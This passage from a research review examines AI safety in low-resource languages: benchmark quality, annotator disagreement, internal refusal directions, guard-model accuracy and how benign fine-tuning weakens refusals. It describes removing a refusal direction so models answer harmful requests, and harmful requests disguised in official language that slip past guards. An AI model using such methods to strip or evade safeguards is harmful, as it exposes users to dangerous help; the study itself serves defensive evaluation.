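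Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 7 focused mainly on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability tests. Researchers evidently know how to collect native material in these languages but have seldom done so for safety. Central Asian languages, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and many languages of sub-Saharan Africa were largely absent.

The benchmarks with the best local content often reported their results badly. BengaliMoralBench got full marks for cultural grounding but one point out of six for transparency and readiness for use. Wu rescored 12 of the benchmarks without seeing the first ratings, and gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time but came within one point 92% of the time. The scores are therefore approximate, but the large gaps are probably real.

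### When local annotators disagree

Local annotators may not represent everyone who speaks the language. About two-thirds of the people who wrote prompts for AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark covering eight countries, came from one country, probably Egypt. Azime and colleagues list their Swahili annotators under Kenya, although the Swahili situations also cover Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

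People from the same country disagree too. *IndicSafe* includes one prompt asking why religious conversion is dangerous and another asking whether blocking social media apps is necessary for India's security. Some Indians would consider these fair political questions, while others would see an attack on a minority or an excuse for censorship. Annotators are more likely to disagree about these prompts than about instructions for burning down a house.

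Benchmark makers need one correct label per item and get it in different ways. In *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer settled disagreements, and annotators followed guidelines to mark an answer unsafe if it felt "60/40 unsafe". *LinguaSafe* sent disputed cases to experts. In *TukaBench*, Akinode and colleagues took a majority vote of three native speakers on each answer and dropped the answers on which all three differed. This removes some of the cases where culture may matter most.

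In *AfriGuard*, all three annotators ultimately agreed on whether a prompt was safe 98.8% of the time on average, and 100% of the time in four languages. Where agreement was low at first, the researchers told annotators so and asked them to review their work, without saying which items were in dispute. This would have corrected careless mistakes, but it may also have led annotators to guess what their colleagues had chosen. The final figures therefore don't show how much the annotators originally disagreed, but publishing the first round of labels would.

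A majority vote can also miss harm to a minority. Suppose an insult targets a group that makes up a fifth of a language's speakers. Three annotators chosen at random would include nobody from that group about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and members of the group would form a majority only about 10% of the time. Recruiting annotators from the targeted group would help, but researchers must then decide which groups count, and members of the same group can disagree.

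Some disagreements are about facts rather than values. Some *AfriGuard* annotators rejected situations as unrealistic because they had never heard of them, and the researchers then found news articles and Facebook posts about similar cases. Such evidence could settle whether a situation is realistic, but not whether a joke about a caste is acceptable.

A deployer can avoid part of the problem by writing its rules down. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark in ten African languages built from local experts' questions, marks conversations by whether they comply with a stated policy. If a clinic did this, its annotators would only have to agree on whether an answer broke the clinic's rule, not on whether frank advice about contraception is offensive. Patients and staff might still object to the rule, so the clinic would have to decide who has the authority to set it.

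## What happens to refusal inside the model

Grading a model's answers can show that it helped with a harmful request in Hausa, but not why. The model may have no usable internal sign that the request is harmful, or it may have one that doesn't lead to a refusal, and these problems need different fixes. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the numbers that open-weight models compute internally while processing harmful prompts.

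### Finding a refusal direction

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of several thousand numbers and passes that list through a few dozen layers, each of which changes it. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The last token's hidden state matters most here, because the model begins its answer from it.

To find a refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtract:

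refusal direction = mean state for harmful prompts − mean state for harmless prompts

If each state had only two numbers, and the average state was (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the direction would be the difference, (4, 0).

Subtraction finds any difference between the two groups of prompts, including topic or style. To check that a direction controls refusal, researchers have to add or remove it and see what the model does. Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with English prompts in 2024. When they removed the direction from the hidden states, models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones.

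### Four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the English refusal direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a test set called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then wrote a localised version of each. Some changes were small. In one Swahili pair, the two versions of a request to open a fake bank account differ only in the word for "fake".

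The main measurements cover Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, as in English, and calculated how much of the English direction the result contained:

retained component = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

Here r_en is the English direction and r_lang is the difference in the other language. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the products. If r_en is (4, 0) and r_lang is (1, 3), the retained component is 4/16, or 25%.

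For Llama's literal Swahili prompts, the ratio is 4.73/17.32, or about 27%. The Swahili difference was also only about 59% as long as the English one, and at equal length the ratio would have been 46%. For Qwen's literal Hausa prompts, the ratio is 3.03/311.94, or just under 1%.

On literal prompts, 11 of the 12 model-language pairs retained less than 10% of the English direction. Six of these had negative values, meaning that the difference pointed slightly the other way. The exception was Llama in Swahili. Swahili scored −7% in Mistral and −1% in Qwen, so the language alone does not explain Llama's higher value.

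Localising the prompts changed little. Llama's Swahili figure was 28% with localised prompts, and within each language the literal and localised differences pointed in almost the same direction. Part of this similarity comes from the method, because the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both. They concluded that safety training in English does not reliably transfer to these four languages.

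### The case for a universal direction

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports nearly the opposite. The researchers translated English prompts into 13 languages, including German, Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba, and tested models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts made the models answer far more harmful prompts in the other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and the models then typically answered close to 90% or more of the harmful prompts. The directions were roughly parallel at the layers where the researchers extracted them.

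The claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model already refuses reliably. Before any intervention, three of the models answered 57–83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, but at most 29% in any other language. Yoruba is therefore the only one of the 14 languages that resembles Oppong and colleagues' four. Adding the English direction to a Gemma model cut the share of harmful Yoruba prompts it answered from 58% to 28%, but in most languages the share fell to zero.

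### Safety training that carries over from English

If a model uses the same refusal mechanism across languages, training that mechanism in English should improve safety in other languages too. Several teams have tested this with preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on 24,576 English pairs and gave them toxic openings to continue in 17 languages. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. After the training, this rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama3-8B. The same neurons responded to toxic text in different languages, and the English training dampened them. However, avoiding toxic text is a different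 task from refusing a request, and none of the languages was as poorly resourced as Twi.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusal in 12 European languages. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal direction had already been removed, on 2,889 English pairs. In the six less-resourced languages, including Polish, Slovenian and Latvian, the smaller model's average unsafe response rate fell from 59.0% to 3.3%. The larger model's average fell from 68.7% to 9.1%, but its rate in Slovenian was still 19.8%.

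Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training on English alone is not enough. For the larger model, training on all 12 languages brought the average down to 0.8%. The smaller model did better with English alone than with all 12 (3.3% against 6.0%), but it began answering many Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts in another language. A refusal in English counts as safe even if the user can't read it. Meta had also already given the starting models safety training, so the English pairs may have restored an existing tendency to refuse in Slovenian.

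*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample in Swahili. After preference training in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, Qwen-3-8B's unsafe response rate fell from 14.0% to 8.9% in Italian but stayed at 94.9% in Swahili. Neither language was in the training data.

Li and colleagues found that training carried over best to languages in which a model could match sentences to their English translations. An 8-billion-parameter model may do this well in Slovenian and badly in Swahili, which could explain both results.

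### Does weak overlap mean a failure to refuse?

Oppong and colleagues measured hidden states but did not grade whether the model's answers were refusals or harmful help. They call their evidence correlational. A low retained component could mean that the model doesn't refuse in Hausa, that it refuses through some other mechanism, or that the measurement missed the signal.

A model could also plausibly decline a Hausa request through a component that barely overlaps with the averaged English direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions that control refusal in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, and that removing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

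The measurement also has weaknesses. The harmless prompts in English came from a different collection than those in the African languages, and the Twi prompts came from a set of parallel English–Twi text, so some of the mismatch between English and Twi may reflect the choice of harmless text. The retained components describe only the sixteenth layer, which the researchers chose without checking that changing the direction there alters refusal.

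*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* shows how misleading it can be to look at only one layer. It measured the share of harmful prompts in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered before and after changes to the English refusal direction.

| Language | No change | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
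| Belarusian | 25% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

The test extracted the English direction at layer 30, where it had almost no overlap with the Bashkir direction. Oppong and colleagues found much the same for Hausa. The overlap appeared at around layers 35 to 40. Yet removing the English direction eliminated about four-fifths of the few refusals the model gave in Bashkir, and adding it produced many new ones. In this model, at least, near-zero overlap at one layer did not mean that Bashkir refusals used a separate route. The Bashkir translations are a weakness of the test, because the person who checked them relied on Russian and Turkish.

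Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average was about 1%, which they read as a near-total failure to refuse. But the probability was highest for Hausa (3.6%, compared with 0.2% for Swahili), even though Hausa's overlap with English was close to zero or negative in every model. The measure also misses refusals that use other words or languages. Qwen answered one Twi request for an offensive joke with a useless but harmless reply in French, apologising and saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof.

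Native speakers read the models' answers and noted patterns, but they did not count refusals. They found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, which fits its higher retained component. The paper also cites a Mistral answer that offered to find a buyer for stolen goods as proof that the model understood Swahili and still complied. But the note beside that example describes the model's understanding of the prompt as limited.

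### Recognising harm without refusing

A study with graded answers comes closer to separating these explanations. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. A model graded the answers. It agreed with people on 92.5% of a sample of 600 low-resource answers, and most of its errors were labelling other answers as refusals.

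Oppong and colleagues also studied two of the models and two of the languages, so the results can be compared, although the prompts differed.

| Model and language | Retained component, literal prompts (Oppong and colleagues) | Harmful prompts refused (Aziz and colleagues) | Harmless prompts refused (Aziz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
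| Qwen, Swahili | −1.1% | 22.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen, Amharic | −1.2% | 4.4% | 5.4% |

Llama in Swahili has the highest overlap and the most refusals, as Oppong and colleagues would expect. Its refusal in Swahili is still a poor safeguard compared with English, where it refused 92.7% of harmful prompts. Qwen's overlap is almost identical in Swahili and Amharic, yet it refused five times as many harmful prompts in Swahili. Four model-language pairs are too few to establish how closely overlap tracks refusal, but Qwen's Swahili result shows that a model can refuse selectively with no measured overlap.

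Aziz and colleagues then scored each prompt by how far its hidden state lay along a direction computed from the ten high-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. The hidden states still contained information about harm, but the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downwards. For example, a hypothetical model might refuse whenever the score passes 5. If harmful prompts averaged 8 in English and 4 in Amharic, while harmless ones averaged 2 and 1, the two kinds would still be distinguishable in Amharic, but few harmful prompts would trigger a refusal.

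Adding the direction restored many refusals, but it had to be added more strongly for low-resource languages. The researchers trained a small classifier on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to determine when to add it. Refusals of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. The method needs access to the model's hidden states, so a charity that uses its model through an API could not apply it.

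The method did not work everywhere. In Amharic, the classifier correctly flagged 84% of harmful prompts for Qwen, but Qwen still refused fewer than half of all the harmful prompts after the researchers added the direction. A weak harm signal therefore cannot fully explain the missing refusals in Amharic.

Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on LoDNA's Twi and Hausa prompts. It would need harmless prompts matched across languages, and native speakers to sort the answers into refusals, harmful help and failures to understand. Researchers would repeat the test with the English refusal direction removed, then with it added, and use a random direction as a control.

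If the model often refused in Hausa and still did so after the English direction was removed, it would be refusing through a different mechanism. If removing the direction stopped those refusals, the model would be using the English mechanism in Hausa, and the layer-16 measurement would have missed it. If refusals were rare but adding the direction produced them only for harmful prompts, the mechanism would be intact but too weakly triggered. If adding it had no effect or made the model refuse everything, the model would probably need to learn more Hausa before anyone could repair its refusals.

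## Tests of add-on filters

A charity that cannot make its model refuse harmful requests more reliably can still use a guard model to check every message and answer, and several guard models are free to download. The added protection depends on how well the guard model works in the users' language.

Developers usually build a guard by training an existing language model on thousands of prompts and answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The guard learns to output one of those words. Its score for a message is the probability it gives to "unsafe", and the software flags the message if the score passes a threshold, commonly 0.5.

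Most guards are trained to detect a fixed list of harms, such as violent crime, hate, self-harm and privacy violations. A policy-reading guard receives written rules along with each message and checks whether the message breaks them. ASHABot's developers, who had to block questions about the sex of a fetus, could give a policy-reading guard that rule in one sentence, while a fixed-category guard would probably need new training examples. Somebody still has to decide the rules. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o can also act as guards with suitable instructions.

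### False alarms when harm is rare

In a hypothetical example, a clinic's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a month, 50 of them harmful. Its filter catches 90% of harmful messages in English and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In the local language, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 6%.

| | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
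| 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| 60% detection, 6% false alarms | 30 | 20 | 597 | 5% |

If a nurse needs two minutes to check each flagged message, the English flags take about eight hours a month and the local-language flags about 21. If the software blocks flagged messages automatically, 597 harmless questions go unanswered.

Researchers often report a single figure, the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages caught (recall) with the share of flags that are correct (precision):

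F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. In a test where half of the messages were harmful, the two guards above would score 94 and 72 out of 100. At the clinic, where one message in 200 is harmful, they would score 31 and 9. A high F1 score on a benchmark does not mean that most of a clinic's flags will be correct. A deployer needs to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

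### Southeast Asian languages

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compared guards in English and seven other languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. One set of prompts came from English safety tests, and native speakers corrected the translations. Annotators wrote a second set about local topics, such as festivals and landmarks. The third set consisted of requests for content that encouraged people to break local taboos. Every prompt had an English version.

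The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise a guard's performance at every possible threshold. A perfect guard scores 100.

| Guard | General prompts, English / local | Local topics, English / local | Taboos, English / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 92.6 / 84.6 | 94.6 / 84.7 | 46.0 / 32.4 |
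| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 / 78.3 | 95.3 / 86.4 | 45.5 / 40.3 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions | 94.9 / 92.3 | 98.9 / 98.1 | 65.2 / 59.7 |

Changing the language lowered the average guard's score by only five or six points on each set, but some guards failed badly in particular languages. On the general prompts, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 9.2% of harmless prompts in English, 36.3% in Burmese and 45.4% in Tamil. At the Tamil rate, the clinic above would get about 4,500 false alarms a month. The older Llama Guard 3 stayed between 10% and 16% in every language, so a charity that upgraded to the newer version could have made its Tamil service much worse. OpenAI's moderation service raised no false alarms in Burmese, but only because it flagged nothing, so it also missed roughly 350 harmful prompts.

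The guards scored about 36 points lower on taboos than on general prompts, even in English. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to poor cultural understanding, but the gap overstates the problem. A guard that guessed at random would score about the same as the percentage of prompts that are harmful. The paper's false-alarm rates imply that about 58% of the general prompts and 22% of the taboo prompts are harmful, so a guard that guessed at random would also score about 36 points lower on taboos.

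Four annotators reached no clear majority on many of the taboo prompts. For example, Thai annotators disagreed about criticism of the royal family. The benchmark labels such prompts "sensitive" and counts them as safe. Without them, Llama Guard 3 scored 89.9 in English and 78.4 in the local languages. It therefore struggled most with requests that local people also found hard to classify, but even without those requests it scored more than 11 points lower in the local languages.

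Llama Guard 3 misjudged over 99% of pairs in which a safe prompt received a harmful answer, the danger that the pregnant woman in Rajasthan faced. But the benchmark counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful, so in some of these pairs both the prompt and the answer may have been borderline.

A deployer can sometimes improve a guard without retraining it, by lowering the threshold at which it flags content. Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms, so a clinic should test it on its own messages first.

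The results also depend on what the software does with flagged prompts. Without a guard, Llama 3.1 70B gave safe responses to 85.4% of prompts. Blocking the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged raised this to 95.0%, but the share of prompts that got a real answer fell from 81.5% to 61.6%. When the software instead passed flagged prompts to the chatbot with a warning, 91.4% of responses were safe and 69.0% of prompts got a real answer. Some of the lost answers were to harmful requests, so not all of the fall was over-refusal.

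### Training a regional guard

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap by training guards on regional material. Language models wrote prompts from the viewpoint of people in a given country, on topics such as food, festivals and politics, and other models answered them. A model then judged each example ten times, and the average determined whether it was labelled safe, sensitive or harmful. Filtering left about 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers reviewed a sample and rated 8.24% of it as poor quality, with Burmese the worst.

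The largest of the three guards, with 12 billion parameters, scored 95.9 in English and 93.6 in the local languages on general prompts. On prompts about taboos it scored 59.7 and 61.7, so it no longer did worse in the local languages. Qwen3Guard, a strong alternative with 8 billion parameters, scored 54.2 and 47.6 on the same prompts.

The same team built both the guard and this benchmark, so both may reflect the same idea of harm. On SEALS, a separate benchmark of machine-translated prompts, the new guard's lead over Qwen3Guard in the local languages was smaller, 96.9 to 94.4. Gemma-SEA-LION, a general model for the region with 27 billion parameters, had also scored higher on taboos in the earlier tests (65.4 in English and 64.7 in the local languages), without any safety training for this task. Few charities could generate 870,000 examples, but they could write instructions for a general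 model already built for their region.

### African languages

*UbuntuGuard*, by Tassallah Abdullahi and colleagues, tests whether guards can apply local rules. The researchers started from questions written by 155 experts, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, in six African countries. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for the chatbot. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten languages, including Akan, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba.

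The table gives F1 scores for some of the 15 models tested. In the middle column of scores, only the conversation is in an African language.

| Model | Type | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | Fixed categories | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Fixed categories | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | Fixed categories, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
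| DynaGuard (8B) | Policy-reading | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Policy-reading | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | Policy-reading | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | General-purpose | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Every model in the table did worse outside English. If half of the conversations broke a rule, as the design implies, a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67. CultureGuard scored no higher when everything was in an African language, and Llama Guard 3 scored much lower. Fixed-category guards were at a disadvantage, though, because a conversation can break a local rule without matching any of their categories.

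The policy-reading guards did better, but larger versions did not always outperform smaller ones. When everything was translated, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 26 points below the 20-billion one. Among selected models, the error rate on fully translated material was 24% in Swahili but 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

The last column, which the paper calls "fully localised", shows results when both the rules and the conversations were machine-translated. A model graded the translations, and four native speakers checked 20 examples each, in four of the languages. The Igbo translations of the rules averaged only 42.6% for quality, and the researchers discarded about three-quarters of the Igbo test pairs, so some of the fall between the last two columns may come from bad translations of the rules. A clinic whose staff read English would do better to keep the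 rules in English if it uses gpt-oss-safeguard, but DynaGuard scored higher when the rules were translated too.

When Azime and colleagues had models sort prompts in ten African languages into safe and unsafe, general models again mostly beat specialised guards. ShieldGemma, a guard with 9 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 53.1 across the languages. AfriqueQwen, a general model of the same size adapted to African languages, scored 90.6. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the other guards flagged too many harmless ones. A clinic that switched from one guard to another could therefore miss fewer emergencies but spend hours dealing with false alarms.

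The same team trained a guard on its own African data and found it competitive with ShieldGemma, a model over 30 times larger. The guard has only 270 million parameters, so it can run on an ordinary computer. But its training and test prompts came from the same process, so it may do less well on real messages. A deployer with enough labelled real messages can avoid that problem by training a classifier on them, as the PROMPTS service for mothers did.

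### Rules drawn from regional regulation

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. GPT-5 extracted the rules in the original languages, and models then wrote requests, without translating from English, that broke or respected them. The benchmark has 51,000 examples in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese, Turkish and two kinds of French. None of the settings covers a low-resource language of Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

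The researchers then built BabelGuard in two sizes. The version with 1.5 billion parameters answers only "safe" or "unsafe". The version with 7 billion can also read rules, name the rule a message breaks and give a reason in English. The researchers compared both with 11 existing guards, first on plain requests and then on harder ones that hid a violation in official or professional language.

| Guard | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | False alarms on the harder requests |
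|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 1% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 94% | 72% | under 1% |
| BabelGuard (1.5B) | 83% | 57% | 5% |
| BabelGuard (7B) | 99% | 97% | 19% |

The larger BabelGuard had the highest F1 score, but it would not suit every clinic. At these rates, it would catch 48 or 49 of the clinic's 50 harmful messages and raise about 1,890 false alarms. The gpt-oss-safeguard model would catch 36 and raise fewer than 50 false alarms. The harmless requests in this test were meant to mention dangerous subjects, so ordinary messages should cause fewer false alarms.

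The comparison also favours BabelGuard because it was trained on other examples of the same rules. Only gpt-oss-safeguard and the larger version of BabelGuard received the relevant rule with each request, so the fixed-category guards worked without it. Some rules cover duties of AI developers that a content filter is not meant to enforce. On six other multilingual benchmarks, the larger BabelGuard averaged 82 and PolyGuard averaged 77, but BabelGuard's training data included material from the makers of two of those benchmarks.

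The main results pool all 13 settings, so they don't show how much each guard loses outside English. They do suggest that a guard can look adequate on plainly harmful requests and still miss nearly all violations of local rules in bureaucratic language. The benchmark's labels were also uncertain, as individual human annotators agreed with them 88.1% of the time on plain requests but only 72.6% of the time on chatbot answers.

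### The same policy in English and Farsi

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test published by Mozilla.ai that combined work by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, used a policy written for asylum seekers. The policy required answers to reflect dangers such as detention and to note when procedures might have changed. A generic filter would not flag advice telling a political refugee to contact the embassy of their home country, though doing so could expose them to persecution.

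The team put the same 30 questions to three chatbots in English and in Farsi. Three policy-reading guards scored the answers, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. One of the authors, a Farsi speaker with experience of migration research, also scored them. The table compares this author's scores with those the guard FlowJudge gave using the English policy, on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe and compliant).

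| Chatbot | Human score, English answers | Human score, Farsi answers | FlowJudge, English answers | FlowJudge, Farsi answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The human scorer rated all three chatbots worse in Farsi than in English, but FlowJudge rated GPT-4o and Mistral Small better in Farsi. A charity that used FlowJudge to monitor either of those two would have concluded that its Farsi speakers were getting better advice than its English speakers.

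Another guard, Glider, was stricter than the human scorer. Its score for the same answer moved by at least two points in 78 of 180 cases when only the language of the policy changed. FlowJudge's score moved that far in three cases, but this may be because it gives almost everything high marks. The third guard, GPT-5 nano, changed its verdict in about 15% of cases, though some of those changes may be due to random variation between runs.

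The guards also judged the accuracy of legal answers, though none of them could search for the law. Asked how long a rejected asylum seeker in Milan had to appeal, the chatbots gave answers of around 15 and 30 days, and the answers differed between English and Farsi. FlowJudge still rated such answers as factual and fully compliant. A guard without search cannot detect a wrong deadline, and missing an appeal because of one is a serious harm. The exact averages are uncertain because the test used 30 questions and one human scorer.

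### Translating before filtering

Many languages have no guard designed for them. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and CultureGuard's data covers nine, but neither includes a sub-Saharan African language. SEA-Guard covers eight languages, including English, and BabelGuard covers twelve. A Hausa or Quechua service could still use one of these guards, because guards sometimes work in languages they were not built for. PolyGuard covers only one Southeast Asian language, but its smallest version had an F1 score of 80.9 in Vietnamese and 78.3 in Indonesian. Its score in Burmese was only 21.1. Such a service could also translate each message into English and filter the translation.

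The English versions in SEA-SafeguardBench suggest how much perfect translation could improve a guard's results. It would cut Llama Guard 4's false alarm rate in Tamil from 45.4% to 9.2%, but raise Llama Guard 3's average score on general prompts only from 90.4 to 93.9. On taboos, ShieldGemma (9B) scored slightly lower in English (52.2) than in the local languages (55.7). Translation can help a guard that works poorly in the local language, but it doesn't add missing knowledge of what is forbidden in a country such as Myanmar.

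Real translations also lose information, as when a phrase meaning "waters have broken" was translated as "thrown away water". Gaikwad argues, without testing it directly, that translation drops slang, code-mixing, local euphemisms and religious or political references, which may be what makes a message harmful. Translation quality varies greatly between languages. In *UbuntuGuard*, translated conversations scored above 92% for quality in ten African languages but below 1% in Tumbuka, which the researchers dropped. Those translations were from English, while a clinic would need translations into English.

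In the clinic example, the guard catches 90% of harmful messages in English and 60% in the local language. If translation garbles a third of the harmful messages so badly that the guard misses them, it will still catch only 60% after translation. But false alarms could fall from 6% towards 2% if bad translations don't make harmless messages look harmful.

Translation delays every message, and the chatbot's answer must also be translated if the guard checks it. An online service may charge for each translation and will receive patients' private messages. Running free software on a well-equipped laptop, as Gaikwad did, would keep the messages in the clinic, but someone has to maintain the software.

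A clinic could also filter both the original and the translation and flag a message if either looks harmful. That would catch some emergencies that one filter alone would miss. It could also raise as many as 796 false alarms a month, which would take the nurse more than 26 hours to check. The total would be lower if both filters wrongly flagged some of the same messages.

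## What adapting a model to a local language does to its safety

A guard model leaves the chatbot's own model unchanged, but many small deployers also train that model further on local text, compress it to run on cheap hardware, or choose a smaller one to begin with. Any of these choices can leave them with a less safe model, even if nobody intends it and all the new training data are harmless.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

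Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, such as a charity's own questions and answers. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on even harmless examples could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in older Llama and Mistral models after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code.

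In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the type of training data. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 of its main runs, with a median rise of 22 points. Medical exam questions and maths problems mostly did little damage, although the maths problems raised one model's rate by 23 to 35 points.

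The weakened models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. A simple classifier built on the original model's hidden states separated the two almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version. Aziz and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising harmful requests and refusing them in low-resource languages. Repairs may therefore need to restore refusals more than teach the model what is harmful.

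### Changing the language of the examples

Cao and colleagues tested requests in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages, including Hindi, Portuguese, Irish and Tagalog, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They then tested the models with 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language of the training data. The table shows how fine-tuning on the Hindi examples affected the three smallest models.

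| Model | Harmful English prompts answered, before / after | Harmful Hindi prompts answered, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 30.2% / 76.8% | 16.6% / 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 34.5% / 50.5% | 23.0% / 13.7% |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 83.2% / 36.5% | 42.3% / 4.8% |

Fine-tuning on the same data made Gemma much less safe and Qwen apparently safer. Qwen may have been damaged rather than improved, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests afterwards.

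Models with 3 to 4 billion parameters generally changed less, but an English test could miss the change. After training on Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma answered four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. Most of the non-English training made the same model more cautious on English prompts. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably predict these changes, so a deployer can't assume a model is still safe because it still answers ordinary questions well.

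Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe in languages that the new data don't include. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard model flagged 5.2% of its answers to harmful Korean prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, with no detectable change in English. When the researchers left out the Korean examples, the Korean rate still rose to about 18%. Rates also rose in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, which were never in the fine-tuning data.

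The guard overstated the damage. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They found rises of about 6 to 10 points, compared with 14 by the guard's measure. One of the authors, reading smaller samples, found no statistically clear rise.

In Swahili the guard may have erred the other way, by missing unsafe answers. Its results showed almost no change after fine-tuning, but its judgements had matched the team's own labels too rarely to be reliable. The researchers took the Swahili answers that the guard had passed, translated them into English and ran the guard on them again. The flagged rate was then 17.9% before fine-tuning and 25–29% after. Nobody checked the translations, so these figures are uncertain too.

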